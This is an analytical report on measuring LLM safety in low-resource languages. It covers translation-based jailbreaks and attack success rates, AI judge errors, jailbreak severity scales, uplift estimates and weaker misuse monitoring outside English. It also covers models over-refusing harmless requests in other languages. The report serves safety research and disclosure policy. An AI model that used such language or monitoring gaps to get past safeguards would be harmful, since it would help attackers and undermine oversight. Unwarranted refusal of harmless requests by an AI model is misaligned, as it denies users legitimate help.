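With one harmful answer in ten, the model no longer appears safe, but ten answers are too few to establish the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the scorers had judged that one answer harmless, the measured rate would have been zero.

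Even this division is only an illustration, because the scorers judged harm and understanding separately. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8%, so some of its harmful answers must have been to requests it had not understood. It was also the model that repeated requests, and the scorers may have counted a repeated insult as harmful.

The comprehension rate also has problems. GPT-4o mini scored 50% in English, though it surely understood more than half of the requests. It refused 47% of them, so the scorers probably didn't count a bare refusal as a sign of understanding. But Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English requests and scored 98%, which is possible only if they counted nearly all of its refusals. Perhaps Gemini's refusals mentioned the subject of the request and GPT-4o mini's didn't.

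Some of the gaps do look real. GPT-4o mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, where it showed understanding of 72% of the requests. With 120 answers in each language, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 12 points. But according to the paper's opening summary, attack success rose for most models in the Nigerian languages. That is true of Pidgin, where it rose for four of the six models, but not of Yoruba, where it rose for only two.

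Misunderstanding doesn't explain every low rate either. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that could use outside tools, and checked separately whether each model understood the same request without them. When small open-weight models went ahead with a tool, harmful results were less common in four low-resource languages than in English. The rate was 16 points lower for requests the models hadn't understood, and still 10 points lower for requests they had. For commercial models, the corresponding rate was higher in all six languages tested than in English.

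Researchers also differ in how they count garbled answers. Anyanwu and colleagues kept them in the total. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) calculates its percentages from scored answers only, and warns that a model that often gets stuck in a loop is therefore measured on a smaller, non-random set of answers. If a model loops on 70 of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to three of the other 30, its attack success rate is 3% under the first method and 10% under the second.

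### Refused, jailbroken or deflected

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, dealt with the same confusion by adding a third label. They built a test in English and seven African languages and sent it to 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, labelled an answer "jailbroken" if it gave the harmful help, "refused" if it openly declined, and "deflected" if it did neither, usually because the model had misunderstood or wandered off the subject. The averages cover six of the seven African languages:

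| Label | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken | 16% | 17% |
| Refused | 78% | 63% |
| Deflected | 6% | 20% |

Judged by refusals alone, safeguards appeared 15 points weaker in the African languages, but the rate of harmful answers barely changed. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that a lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean that anyone has bypassed a model's safeguards.

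The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's attack success rate rose from 14% in English to 33% in the African languages, while Grok-4's fell from 23% to 9%.

To check whether deflection reflected poor understanding, the team also sent harmless requests, which a model has little reason to evade. Across the eight models with published results, the share of off-target answers to these requests rose from about 13% in English to 28% in the African languages, so misunderstanding probably explains much of the increase. It can't explain every deflection, because the judge was also told to give evasive answers the same label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, deflected 22% of the harmful requests in English, which it understands well.

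A deflected request shows little about what the model would do if it understood. In one language, Grok-3 deflected 50% of a set of locally written requests and had an attack success rate of 13%. The newer Grok-4.3 deflected only 27%, but its attack success rate was 18%. Better understanding seems to have turned some deflections into harmful answers. But when the team mixed English into the requests, the models deflected less often without consistently becoming more harmful.

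Refusals can also be misleading. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two open-weight models in English and 11 other languages. One refused harmful requests about as often in every language, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 6% in English to between 13% and 24% in the other languages. A single combined safety score would have hidden this. The format of a request can also matter. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of 12 Indian languages in which a rigid data format raised the number of refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

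A model can also give a harmful answer without openly complying with a harmful request. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing tests for missing answers that accept a user's dangerous assumption. For example, a model may give a polite, fluent and dangerous reply to someone who asks how much of a poisonous herb to give a feverish child.

### Can the judge read the answer?

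Akinode and colleagues asked native speakers to check their AI judge. For each of six African languages, three speakers labelled the answers that five models gave to the same 50 requests, for a total of 1,500 answers. The judge's labels matched the majority of the speakers 65% of the time, and this rate ranged from 57% to 80% by language. Two newer AI judges did only slightly better, at 68% and 70%.

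The native speakers labelled 33% of these answers jailbroken. The AI judge's average for the same five models on the full test was 18%. The 50 requests may have been harder than the rest, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the judge missed many harmful answers. The team did not run the same check in English, where AI judges tend to be more reliable. If the judge missed more harmful answers in the African languages than in English, the nearly equal rates of 16% and 17% hide a real gap between the languages.

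The same error could explain much of Grok-4's apparent improvement outside English. The judge put the attack success rate at 9% in the African languages, but native speakers put it at 20% on the subset they checked, close to the 23% in English. Zhang and colleagues also found Grok models weakest in English, and their human checkers nearly always agreed with their AI judge. The pattern may therefore be real, but its size is much less certain.

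A made-up example shows how a judge can create or hide a gap. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in both English and another language. In English, the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones:

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%

Suppose the model behaves identically in both languages. If the judge catches only 60% of the harmful answers in the other language, the measured rate there is 16%, and the model looks safer than in English. If the judge still catches 90% but wrongly flags 20% of the safe answers, perhaps because it misreads garbled text, the measured rate is 34%.

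AI judges have particular trouble when harm depends on context. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a test in 28 languages in which AI judges struggled to recognise subtle prejudice. An insult that relies on a local stereotype may contain no word that these judges associate with abuse.

Many teams translate the answers back into English before judging them, as the Brown team and Deng and colleagues both did in 2023. This allows an English-speaking judge to assess them but adds another chance for error. Translation may turn broken text into smooth English, so that a useless answer reads like competent advice, or it may lose the detail that made an answer dangerous.

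Native speakers avoid most of these problems, but they are expensive and studies usually employ only a few. Anyanwu and colleagues had two scorers per language and measured how well they agreed using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The pairs scored between 0.64 and 1.00, which is good. Someone else settled the disagreements, changing 341 scores. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two people who studied the same instructions can make the same mistake. Some answers are also ambiguous. In the TukaBench check, the three speakers chose three different labels for 6% of the answers, and for 14% in one language.

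### Broken translations

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, covered many more languages than most studies, testing ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To isolate what translation changed, the study left out requests that a model had already answered unsafely in English:

bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ requests answered safely in English

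The average bypass rate ranged from 21.9% for the most resistant model to 44.4% for the least resistant. These rates are far higher than those in the two May studies, where most models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of plain requests in low-resource languages. Part of the difference may be real, since the May studies probably did not cover most of Migone's languages, but the method of calculation also contributes to it.

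A bypass rate counts requests whose answers became unsafe after translation, but not those whose answers became safer. A model that answers each request unsafely 20% of the time, at random and regardless of language, has no language gap. But its bypass rate would still be about 20%, because about 20% of the requests it answered safely in English would get unsafe answers in the other language.

A researcher can estimate how much of a bypass rate comes from translation by rewording the English requests and counting how many results change anyway. *Lost in Translation* (2026) made this comparison in tests for social bias. Of the results that showed a clear bias in English, 55% no longer did after translation, and 32% no longer did after rewording in English. More than half of the apparent effect of translation could therefore have come from any change of wording. The models' answers also became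 less consistent in the other languages, which lowered the bias scores, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that the models were fairer in those languages.

Migone's own checks show that the ranking of models is fragile. The study estimated the same bypass rates in three ways, which differed in how they accounted for the English results. Nine of the ten models changed rank between methods, even though the models' answers were the same. A headline naming the safest or least safe model could therefore depend on a choice of method that few readers would notice.

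The ordering of languages is uncertain for a different reason. Bypass rates were high in certain language families, and the pattern was similar across models, but it was confounded with broken translations, so the high rates might reflect either weak safeguards or poor translation in those languages. The models did differ significantly in which languages gave them the most trouble, and this finding held up under all of Migone's checks. Bad translation therefore can't explain everything, though it may explain much of the ordering.

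A bad translation can raise or lower the reported success rate. If it hides the harmful part of a request, the model may give a harmless answer, which lowers the rate. But a judge comparing that answer with the original English request may misread it, which could raise the rate. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that translation leaves some kinds of harm almost intact but distorts or removes others. An average over several kinds of request can therefore change because of how one kind was translated.

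Researchers can test how much translation affects their results. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the cost of safety training across six languages, used three checks. An automatic tool scored the translations, and the difference between the best and worst languages was much smaller than the effect under study. Native speakers then rated 50 requests in each language for naturalness and faithfulness to the original. Finally, the team translated every answer back into English and judged it again. The main result held each time. Such checks reduce the doubt but don't remove it. *Reasoning-Guided Translation* used an AI judge to check its translations, but the judge was lenient, so the team couldn't rule out subtle changes in wording.

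### Western requests and local harms

A success rate can be a poor measure even when the test requests are translated perfectly, because most collections of harmful requests come from English-speaking countries and omit many dangers specific to other places. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that a model can do well on a language test and still fail on local idioms, norms or threats.

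TukaBench shows how much the choice of requests can change the result. Akinode and colleagues used a well-known English collection in a faithful translation, then adapted the same requests to African settings. They also had people in Nigeria write new ones, for example about local examinations. Averaging the nine models whose results the paper gives in full for each set produces these attack success rates:

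| Requests | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from the English collection | 6% | 15% |
| Adapted to African settings | 17% | 20% |
| Newly written in Nigeria, then localised | 22% | 20% |

The team emphasises that the local requests drew more harmful answers, but they did so in English too, so the language gap shrinks from nine points to three and then slightly reverses. The reversal may come from how the team chose the new requests. The writers worked in English, and the team used GPT-5.2 to remove requests that the model easily refused, so the remaining ones were probably harder than average for English safeguards. The same AI judge labelled all of these answers, and the native speakers' check suggests that it undercounted harmful ones in the African languages.

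*How I Aligned Your Model*, by contrast, found that localised requests lowered the attack success rate for most of the leading models it tested and raised it for others. Adding local details doesn't always make a request harder to refuse, so a single test can't show how far translated collections overestimate or underestimate the danger.

The choice of requests also helps explain why rates for the same model can differ so much. In the Nigerian study, GPT-4o mini's rate was 18% in English, before any translation. That was already higher than any rate Marx and Dunaiski found with plain requests from a standard English collection.

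The type of harm matters even more when deciding what to publish. In the Nigerian study, most of the average increase from English to Pidgin came from requests for cultural stereotypes and discrimination, where the attack success rate rose from 26% to 44%. The scorers counted both negative and overly flattering generalisations about a group as harmful. For harmful instructions, the category most people associate with jailbreaks, the rate was 27% in both languages. The average gap is thus a reasonable warning to Pidgin speakers that a model may repeat prejudice about their neighbours, but it is not evidence that switching to Pidgin helps someone get dangerous instructions.

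### When a wrong rate is published

An inflated success rate can alarm people who would have benefited from the model and lead a developer to work on the wrong language. It also publicizes a weakness that may not exist. An outsider might waste time trying to exploit it, or might try languages at random and find a real weakness.

Migone is a vice president at Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual training data and so has a reason to favour the more alarming reading. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, which appears to announce the same study, reports 210,000 pairs of models and requests, but a large sample does not correct for broken translations. Welo Data's own summary, *Global Security Blind Spots*, says that simple translation is enough to get past safeguards in many cases. The paper itself is more careful, and the doubts it raises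 about both rankings are among its most useful results.

A deflated attack success rate draws less attention than an inflated one but may do more harm. If a Nigerian health service wanted a Yoruba chatbot and picked the model with the lowest attack success rate in the Nigerian study, it would choose Qwen3 32B, which understood 8% of the Yoruba requests. Staff would soon notice that the chatbot was useless and might replace it with a newer version that understood Yoruba well, while still trusting a safety result that came from the old version's failure to understand. The developer would have seen no problem to fix. Anyanwu and colleagues recommend publishing comprehension rates beside attack success rates and treating a model's apparent safety in a language it barely understands as unproven.

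These errors also affect how much detail is worth publishing. A detailed ranking of languages would be convenient for an outsider, but it is one of the least reliable results in Migone's data. A group average would give most readers better evidence than a list of precise-looking percentages, if it were published with the comprehension rate, the number of answers scored and the kinds of request used.

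## How much would a published finding help someone who wants to cause harm?

Most published findings about low-resource languages would probably give an attacker little help. The harmful answers are often vague or wrong, and the attacker could often get the same help from a search engine or a less guarded model. The main exception would be a weakness that let people get expert help with something like a biological weapon from a very capable model. Such a weakness could have the same attack success rate as one that gives an attacker little help.

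### From an answer to uplift

An attack success rate measures the share of harmful requests that a model answers. An answer gives an attacker uplift only if it is correct, complete enough to use, and they could not have got equivalent help elsewhere. Suppose a team sends 100 requests in a low-resource language and gets 30 harmful answers. Experts judge six of the 30 usable, and a web search finds equivalent help for five of those six. The attack success rate is 30%, but only one of the 100 requests produced usable help that the search did not. That one answer could still matter a great deal if it concerned a weapon.

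For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to measure uplift rather than whether a model follows its developer's rules. It recommends involving subject experts and studying what people achieve with the model instead of relying on fixed questions. Testers also need a baseline, meaning the resources, expertise, time and tools a person would have without the model.

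The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes comparisons between novices with and without access to a model. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference between them is the uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

A trial that compares people who have only a search engine with people who also have the model measures what the model adds. Measuring what a published finding adds would require a third group that also had the paper. Suppose 10% of people succeed with a search engine, 15% succeed when they also have the model, and 17% succeed when they have read the paper too. The paper then adds two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each of the last two groups. Nobody is likely to run that trial for one paper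 about one language, so estimates of what publication adds will have to rest mostly on indirect evidence.

### How good are the answers?

Earlier work found that complex jailbreaks lowered a model's performance on the task itself, an effect researchers call the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a 2026 paper by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, challenges that. According to the research aggregator PulseAugur, it found that sophisticated jailbreaks reduced the models' abilities very little.

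Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, summarises OpenAI's disclosures about the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, which work on many different requests, in every round of testing before launch. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools, and they did not seem to lower its scores on public tests of hacking skill.

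Both results concern elaborate jailbreaks. Translation is a simple one, and how much it reduces the quality of a model's answers depends on how well the model handles the language. The loss was modest for GPT-4 on a translated knowledge test in 2023, but nearly total for the model in the Nigerian study that understood 8% of the Yoruba requests. The harmful answers the Brown team obtained fell somewhere in between, since they were less detailed than those from an English jailbreak.

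A small loss of accuracy matters more when a task has many steps. Suppose a model describes each step of a ten-step procedure correctly 98% of the time in English and 93% of the time in another language, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all ten steps are right is

- English: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%
- the other language: 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%

Translating the answer back can introduce more errors. An expert might notice a wrong quantity and correct it, but a novice probably wouldn't, and novices most need the model's help. Errors matter much less if there are only a few and the attacker wants a single fact or a short piece of code that they can test immediately.

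Researchers can measure this loss without producing anything dangerous. They could ask the model harmless technical questions of similar length and difficulty in both languages, translate the answers back as an attacker would, and have experts grade them without knowing which language each came from. The result would apply only to the model tested, and a newer model might lose less.

### Help compared with what?

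The same model answer can give one person uplift and another none. Suppose experts mark people's plans for some task out of 100. Without the model, someone who reads English and has a search engine scores 60, while someone who reads only a language with few technical texts scores 30. Anyone who relies only on the model's mediocre answer in that language scores 50. The second person gains 20 points, while the first would do better to ignore the answer.

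A harmful answer in a low-resource language helps an outsider who translates requests out of English only if it is more useful than everything they can already read in English. A speaker of the language may have fewer alternatives, although machine translation gives them access to English web pages too.

The Frontier Model Forum lists baselines for particular languages among the work still to be done. These would record what a person could find by searching the web and consulting reference works in each language. Without them, a tester who finds a harmful answer can't say how much it adds to what is already available.

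English-only tests can also underestimate the danger. Some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so a model may supply details that an English test would never reveal. An answer that would be of little use elsewhere could also be a real help in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

### Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks

According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic proposed a draft scale in early July 2026 for grading jailbreaks by the danger they create. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners helping to develop it. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, covers only cyberattacks, but its reasoning applies more widely.

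Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes effort and skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
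| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Assessors score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and give the jailbreak the lowest level, CJS-0 ("Informational"). Otherwise they add up the four scores and convert the total into a level, up to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

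Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model, so the developer has no quick fix. This is true of many language gaps, because a model's grasp of hundreds of languages is a basic ability that a developer can't simply remove.

Under the draft, a technique also has a lower capability gain if it produces many outputs and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. A garbled answer in a low-resource language would be rated lower for the same reason.

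Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, to illustrate how capability gain depends on an attacker's other options. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak today would provide zero capability gain, and so have a severity level of zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

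A language gap that lets people extract information from a model becomes less serious once they can get that information elsewhere. It can become more serious if the developer releases a more capable model with the same gap. More capable models don't seem to be much better protected. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, reported that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

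### A severe flaw can be safe to publish

The scale rates the severity of a flaw, not the risk of publishing it, and the two can differ because of discoverability. A secret jailbreak scores zero for discoverability and a public one gets the maximum score, so publishing a secret technique raises its severity. But an already obvious technique has the maximum score before anyone writes about it, so its severity is higher even though publishing it adds less risk.

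The technique of translating a harmful request into a low-resource language has been public since at least October 2023, so another paper making the general point would make the weakness almost no easier to find. Naming a particular language could make it easier to find, especially if few people would think to try that language. Publishing requests that native speakers have refined could also make the weakness easier to exploit, which should be assessed separately from how easy it is to find. To estimate the effect of publishing, a team could score the weakness as if it stayed private, score it again as if the planned paper were out, and compare the two scores.

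In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard system security teams use to rate software flaws. Ferreira names capability gain, scope and ease of deployment as criteria, and these correspond closely to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft.

### Two invented findings

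Suppose a team discovers that a popular chatbot refuses to write insults about an ethnic group in English but writes them in a low-resource language. A second team discovers that a leading model refuses in English to help with a severe biological or cyber threat but gives the help in the same low-resource language. Both teams used ordinary machine translation, and both report an attack success rate of 30%. Extending Anthropic's draft to hate speech and biology gives roughly this comparison:

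| Axis | Hate speech | Severe threat |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Little or none | High, if experts confirm that the help is accurate and hard to get elsewhere |
| Breadth | Many insults, but one kind of harm | Depends on how much of the task the model helps with |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | High |
| Discoverability | The same for both | The same for both |

The findings differ mainly in capability gain. People can write insults without a chatbot, so a finding that a model will write them would usually rate as CJS-0. A possible exception is an outsider running a hate campaign in a language they can't write. A model that produced fluent, idiomatic abuse would give that person a new ability, although they could also write the abuse in a language they know and machine-translate it.

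A rating of CJS-0 means only that an attacker learns little of use from reading about the weakness. The hate speech may still hurt the people it insults, and ordinary users may come across it without looking for it.

The breadth of a weakness matters more when the potential harm is severe, because causing serious harm usually takes several steps. If the model helps with only one step, the attacker still has to manage the rest. A weakness that affects nearly every request in a language is therefore more dangerous than one confined to a few phrasings.

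The two teams' findings differ in capability gain, but a typical language study would provide very little information about it. Such a study would measure how many requests worked and how much effort they took. To judge capability gain, the second team would need an expert to read the answers and check what is available elsewhere, and that expert would have to understand the language or trust a translation.

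Some scoring systems leave out capability gain altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × fidelity of the answers)

Suppose the hate-speech technique works on four of five companies' models, eight of ten models and two of three subjects, with 90% fidelity. It would score 7.9. If the severe finding has the same fidelity but affects only one company and one of ten models, and the technique can't be adapted to other subjects, which sets that term to zero, it would score about 3.4. The formula can be useful for ranking how widely a technique works, but here it ranks the hate-speech technique above the finding that matters more to anyone worried about weapons.

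### Why the uplift may be small

Attackers have many better options than translation. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time across weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. Someone who could get what they wanted from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would gain nothing from learning about a language gap in another model's safeguards.

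Stronger safeguards make misuse harder but not impossible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and FAR.AI concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as the weakest model. Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute had eventually jailbroken every system it tested, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

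These results mean that a language gap would matter in fewer cases. A skilled attacker can build a jailbreak that keeps the model's abilities nearly intact, so they have little reason to accept the errors that translation brings. An unskilled attacker can use a poorly guarded model instead. A language gap is therefore most useful to an unskilled attacker who wants something that only the best-guarded models can provide.

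Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its own filters. It tries to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. If other models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers the risk low and would prefer to let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it.

The language studies so far have mostly tested small, cheap or old models. An attacker could usually get comparable help elsewhere, so learning that plain translation gets past the safeguards of one of these models gives them very little.

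### When a language gap could help

One reason to take uplift seriously is that translation might reduce the time and skill an attacker needs. Davies reported that testers needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. If a model gave the same biological help when asked in a low-resource language, anyone with a translation tool could get it without the five hours of work or the testers' skill.

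Better English safeguards could make such a gap more useful to an attacker. Davies also reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. If a developer achieves that in English while a low-resource language still takes ten minutes, switching to that language saves an attacker nearly seven hours, even though it is no easier to attack than before. The developer may have improved both, but outsiders can't tell unless someone tests the new safeguards in both languages.

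Fixes may also be slow. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, describes developers as willing to listen but inclined to dispute a finding's severity. They set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't promise to act. Even a prompt response may fix only part of the problem. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific GPT-5.6 attacks that the UK institute reported. Blocking specific attacks does less to close a language gap, because an attacker can reword the request in the same language.

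Weak monitoring in some languages could add to the danger even if the model refuses equally well in all of them, because an attacker may get many more attempts before the company suspends their account. The Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether safety declines outside English because of the model, the filters around it, or both.

Figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, show how much those extra attempts could matter. In November 2026, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Suppose the first rate applies in two languages, the attempts are independent, and the company suspends an attacker after five attempts in one language but only after 50 in the other:

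- five attempts: 1 − 0.986⁵ ≈ 7%
- 50 attempts: 1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

The attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer is seven times as high, but a study of the model alone would find no language gap. In practice, the increase would probably be smaller because repeated attempts resemble one another, and the answer might be useless. Still, a paper showing that a company's monitoring misses misuse in a named language could help an attacker more than a table of refusal rates.

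The two sides of this argument are mostly about different findings. Ordinary translation tests on widely available models are of little use to attackers, but a gap in a very capable model's filters or monitoring could help them a lot if it covers a subject where that model's help is hard to replace. The evidence for that danger is indirect, since it combines data on how long jailbreaks take in English with assumptions about other languages. Still, the possible harm is severe enough that a team with such a finding shouldn't assume it would help attackers only a little.

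### What evidence of real misuse could show

Confirmed cases of attackers using low-resource languages to get past safeguards would be stronger evidence than these estimates. The reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish about misuse of their services are the natural place to look for them. But a harmful conversation in a low-resource language doesn't by itself show that the user chose the language to get past safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum points out that people who pose a threat do not work only in English. A fraudster who speaks Hausa, for example, may write to a chatbot in Hausa out of habit.

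To show that the language gap mattered, an investigator would need signs that the person chose the language to avoid a refusal. The clearest sign would be a record of the person making a request in English, being refused, and then sending a translation of it. The investigator would still have to check whether the answer was useful and whether the person used it.

If a company reported no such cases, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Suppose ten attackers misuse a service in a language where monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each of them. The chance that the company catches none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If monitoring had a 50% chance of catching each attacker, as it might in English, the chance of missing all ten would be about 0.1%. The company would therefore see the fewest cases in the languages where its monitoring was worst.

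Misuse of open-weight models leaves even less evidence, because someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own computer doesn't send the developer any conversations to review. Attackers who succeed may also go unnoticed because the resulting scam or malware doesn't show which language they used to get help.

A company's lack of misuse reports would be more informative if the company planted test conversations in different groups of languages and recorded how many its monitoring caught. If it caught 90% of the planted conversations in one group and found no real misuse there, outsiders would have some reason to believe that such misuse was rare.

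## Whom does publication help, and does it get the problem fixed?

Publishing findings about a language gap has clearly helped researchers, who reuse each other's test requests and base fixes on published work. There is much less evidence that publication leads companies to fix their products, or that the warning reaches people who speak the language.

### Who can use a published finding

Speakers of a language can act on a finding only if they hear about it, know that it covers a product they use, and have something safer to switch to. Research papers make this difficult because most are in English and identify models by version number, while a free chatbot may not show its users which model it runs on. None of the studies discussed so far measured whether speakers changed what they did after a warning, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

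The 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues suggests a more direct approach, which is to warn speakers in a disclaimer that a model may be less safe in their language. If a company told its Hausa users that it hadn't tested its safeguards in Hausa, the warning would reach the people who need it. An outsider would also learn less from the warning than from a published attack success rate, because untested safeguards may still work.

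The developer of the tested model could learn everything it needs from a private report, although publication adds pressure to act. Other developers need the paper because their models may have the same fault, and so may the copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded and adapted. A researcher can't notify all of these people privately because nobody has a full list of them.

Regulators and buyers can ask for better evidence. A hospital choosing a chatbot could insist on test results in the languages its patients speak. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language and type of harm instead of as a single overall score. Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the score for the worst language. A buyer can use that score even if the developer doesn't name the language, because every other tested language did at least as well.

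Policymakers have shown some interest. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* partly for them. In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. But this doesn't oblige a company to publish a result for any particular language.

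The evidence of benefit is strongest for researchers. The 315 requests that Deng and colleagues translated in 2023 let Zhang and colleagues test 16 models in 2026. *Who Pays More for Safety?* used the same collection to measure how much safety training had improved four models, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe a fix that another team tested on those requests. However, public test requests can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then refuse those particular requests without becoming any safer in the language.

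### From measuring the gap to repairing it

Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 conference and workshop papers and found that those studying only English outnumbered the rest by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. They also found only five leading models whose developers reported any multilingual safety work.

Safety research grew quickly in those years, so other languages could have kept the same small share of it even as the lead of English-only papers grew. If English-only papers made up 75% of the research in both years, a lead of five papers would correspond to a total of ten, and a lead of 83 to a total of 166.

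The August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues shows that more researchers are now working on fixes. It describes more than a dozen methods or datasets, all from 2025 or 2026, for making models safer in other languages. Some of this work came out in the same year as the survey, so the survey can't have prompted all of it. Many of the fixes are for Asian languages, and the review says few researchers have properly tested such methods in African ones.

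### Did a published finding lead to a repair?

The clearest example comes from African languages. In January 2026, *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) showed that filters worked much less well in ten African languages than in English. Nine months later, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) released training data, filters and a tool for detecting refusals, covering English and ten African languages. It cites *UbuntuGuard* and *TukaBench*, the African-language test by Akinode and colleagues, and says that existing tests are too small to be much use for training.

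UbuntuGuard may therefore have influenced the repair. TukaBench probably didn't, because it appeared in June 2026 and the AfriGuard team was already using Google's translation service for its data in May. The team also had funding from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org, and might have done much the same work without either paper.

After training on AfriGuard's examples, one small open-weight model's score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100. The model also gave fewer garbled replies and more often refused properly or suggested something safer. Another model improved at the same task in English but got worse at identifying the type of harm.

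Azime and colleagues also trained a filter that they describe as competitive with models up to 30 times its size. That is a weak comparison, because the larger filter they compare it with scored only 53 in the African languages, and random guessing would score about 50. The team measured all of these gains on its own test set, so the results don't show that any commercial chatbot became safer.

Akinode and colleagues provide some evidence about commercial models. They found that newer generations generally failed less often in African languages, but they did not identify the cause. One way to look for a targeted repair is to check whether the attack success rate fell faster in those languages than in English:

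| Models compared | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | 16.5% to 5.8%, a fall of 65% | 23.5% to 9.3%, a fall of 60% |
| Grok-3 to Grok-4.3 | 32.8% to 17.9%, a fall of 45% | 31.5% to 11.6%, a fall of 63% |

OpenAI's model improved by about the same proportion in both, which looks more like a general improvement than a repair aimed at African languages. Native speakers who checked a sample of the answers also saw a fall, from 47% to 26%. The Grok figures fit a targeted repair better, but the AI judge missed many harmful answers in African languages, so the difference may not be real. Neither comparison shows what the companies changed or whether they had read the research.

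Some of the research reaches the industry quickly. The Frontier Model Forum cited Zhang and colleagues' paper in a brief less than seven weeks after the paper came out. But a developer that read the brief would learn only that there was a problem, not whether to repair the model, its filters or both.

### Training a model to refuse in more languages

The most direct repair is to train the model on examples of good refusals in the affected language. Some methods also show it a safe and an unsafe answer to a harmful request and train it to prefer the safe one. *MPO* (2025) found that three models' preference for the safe answer was much weaker in lower-resource languages. Its method uses the preference in the model's strongest language as a target for the others. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this method worked better than two standard training methods, even with noisy data.

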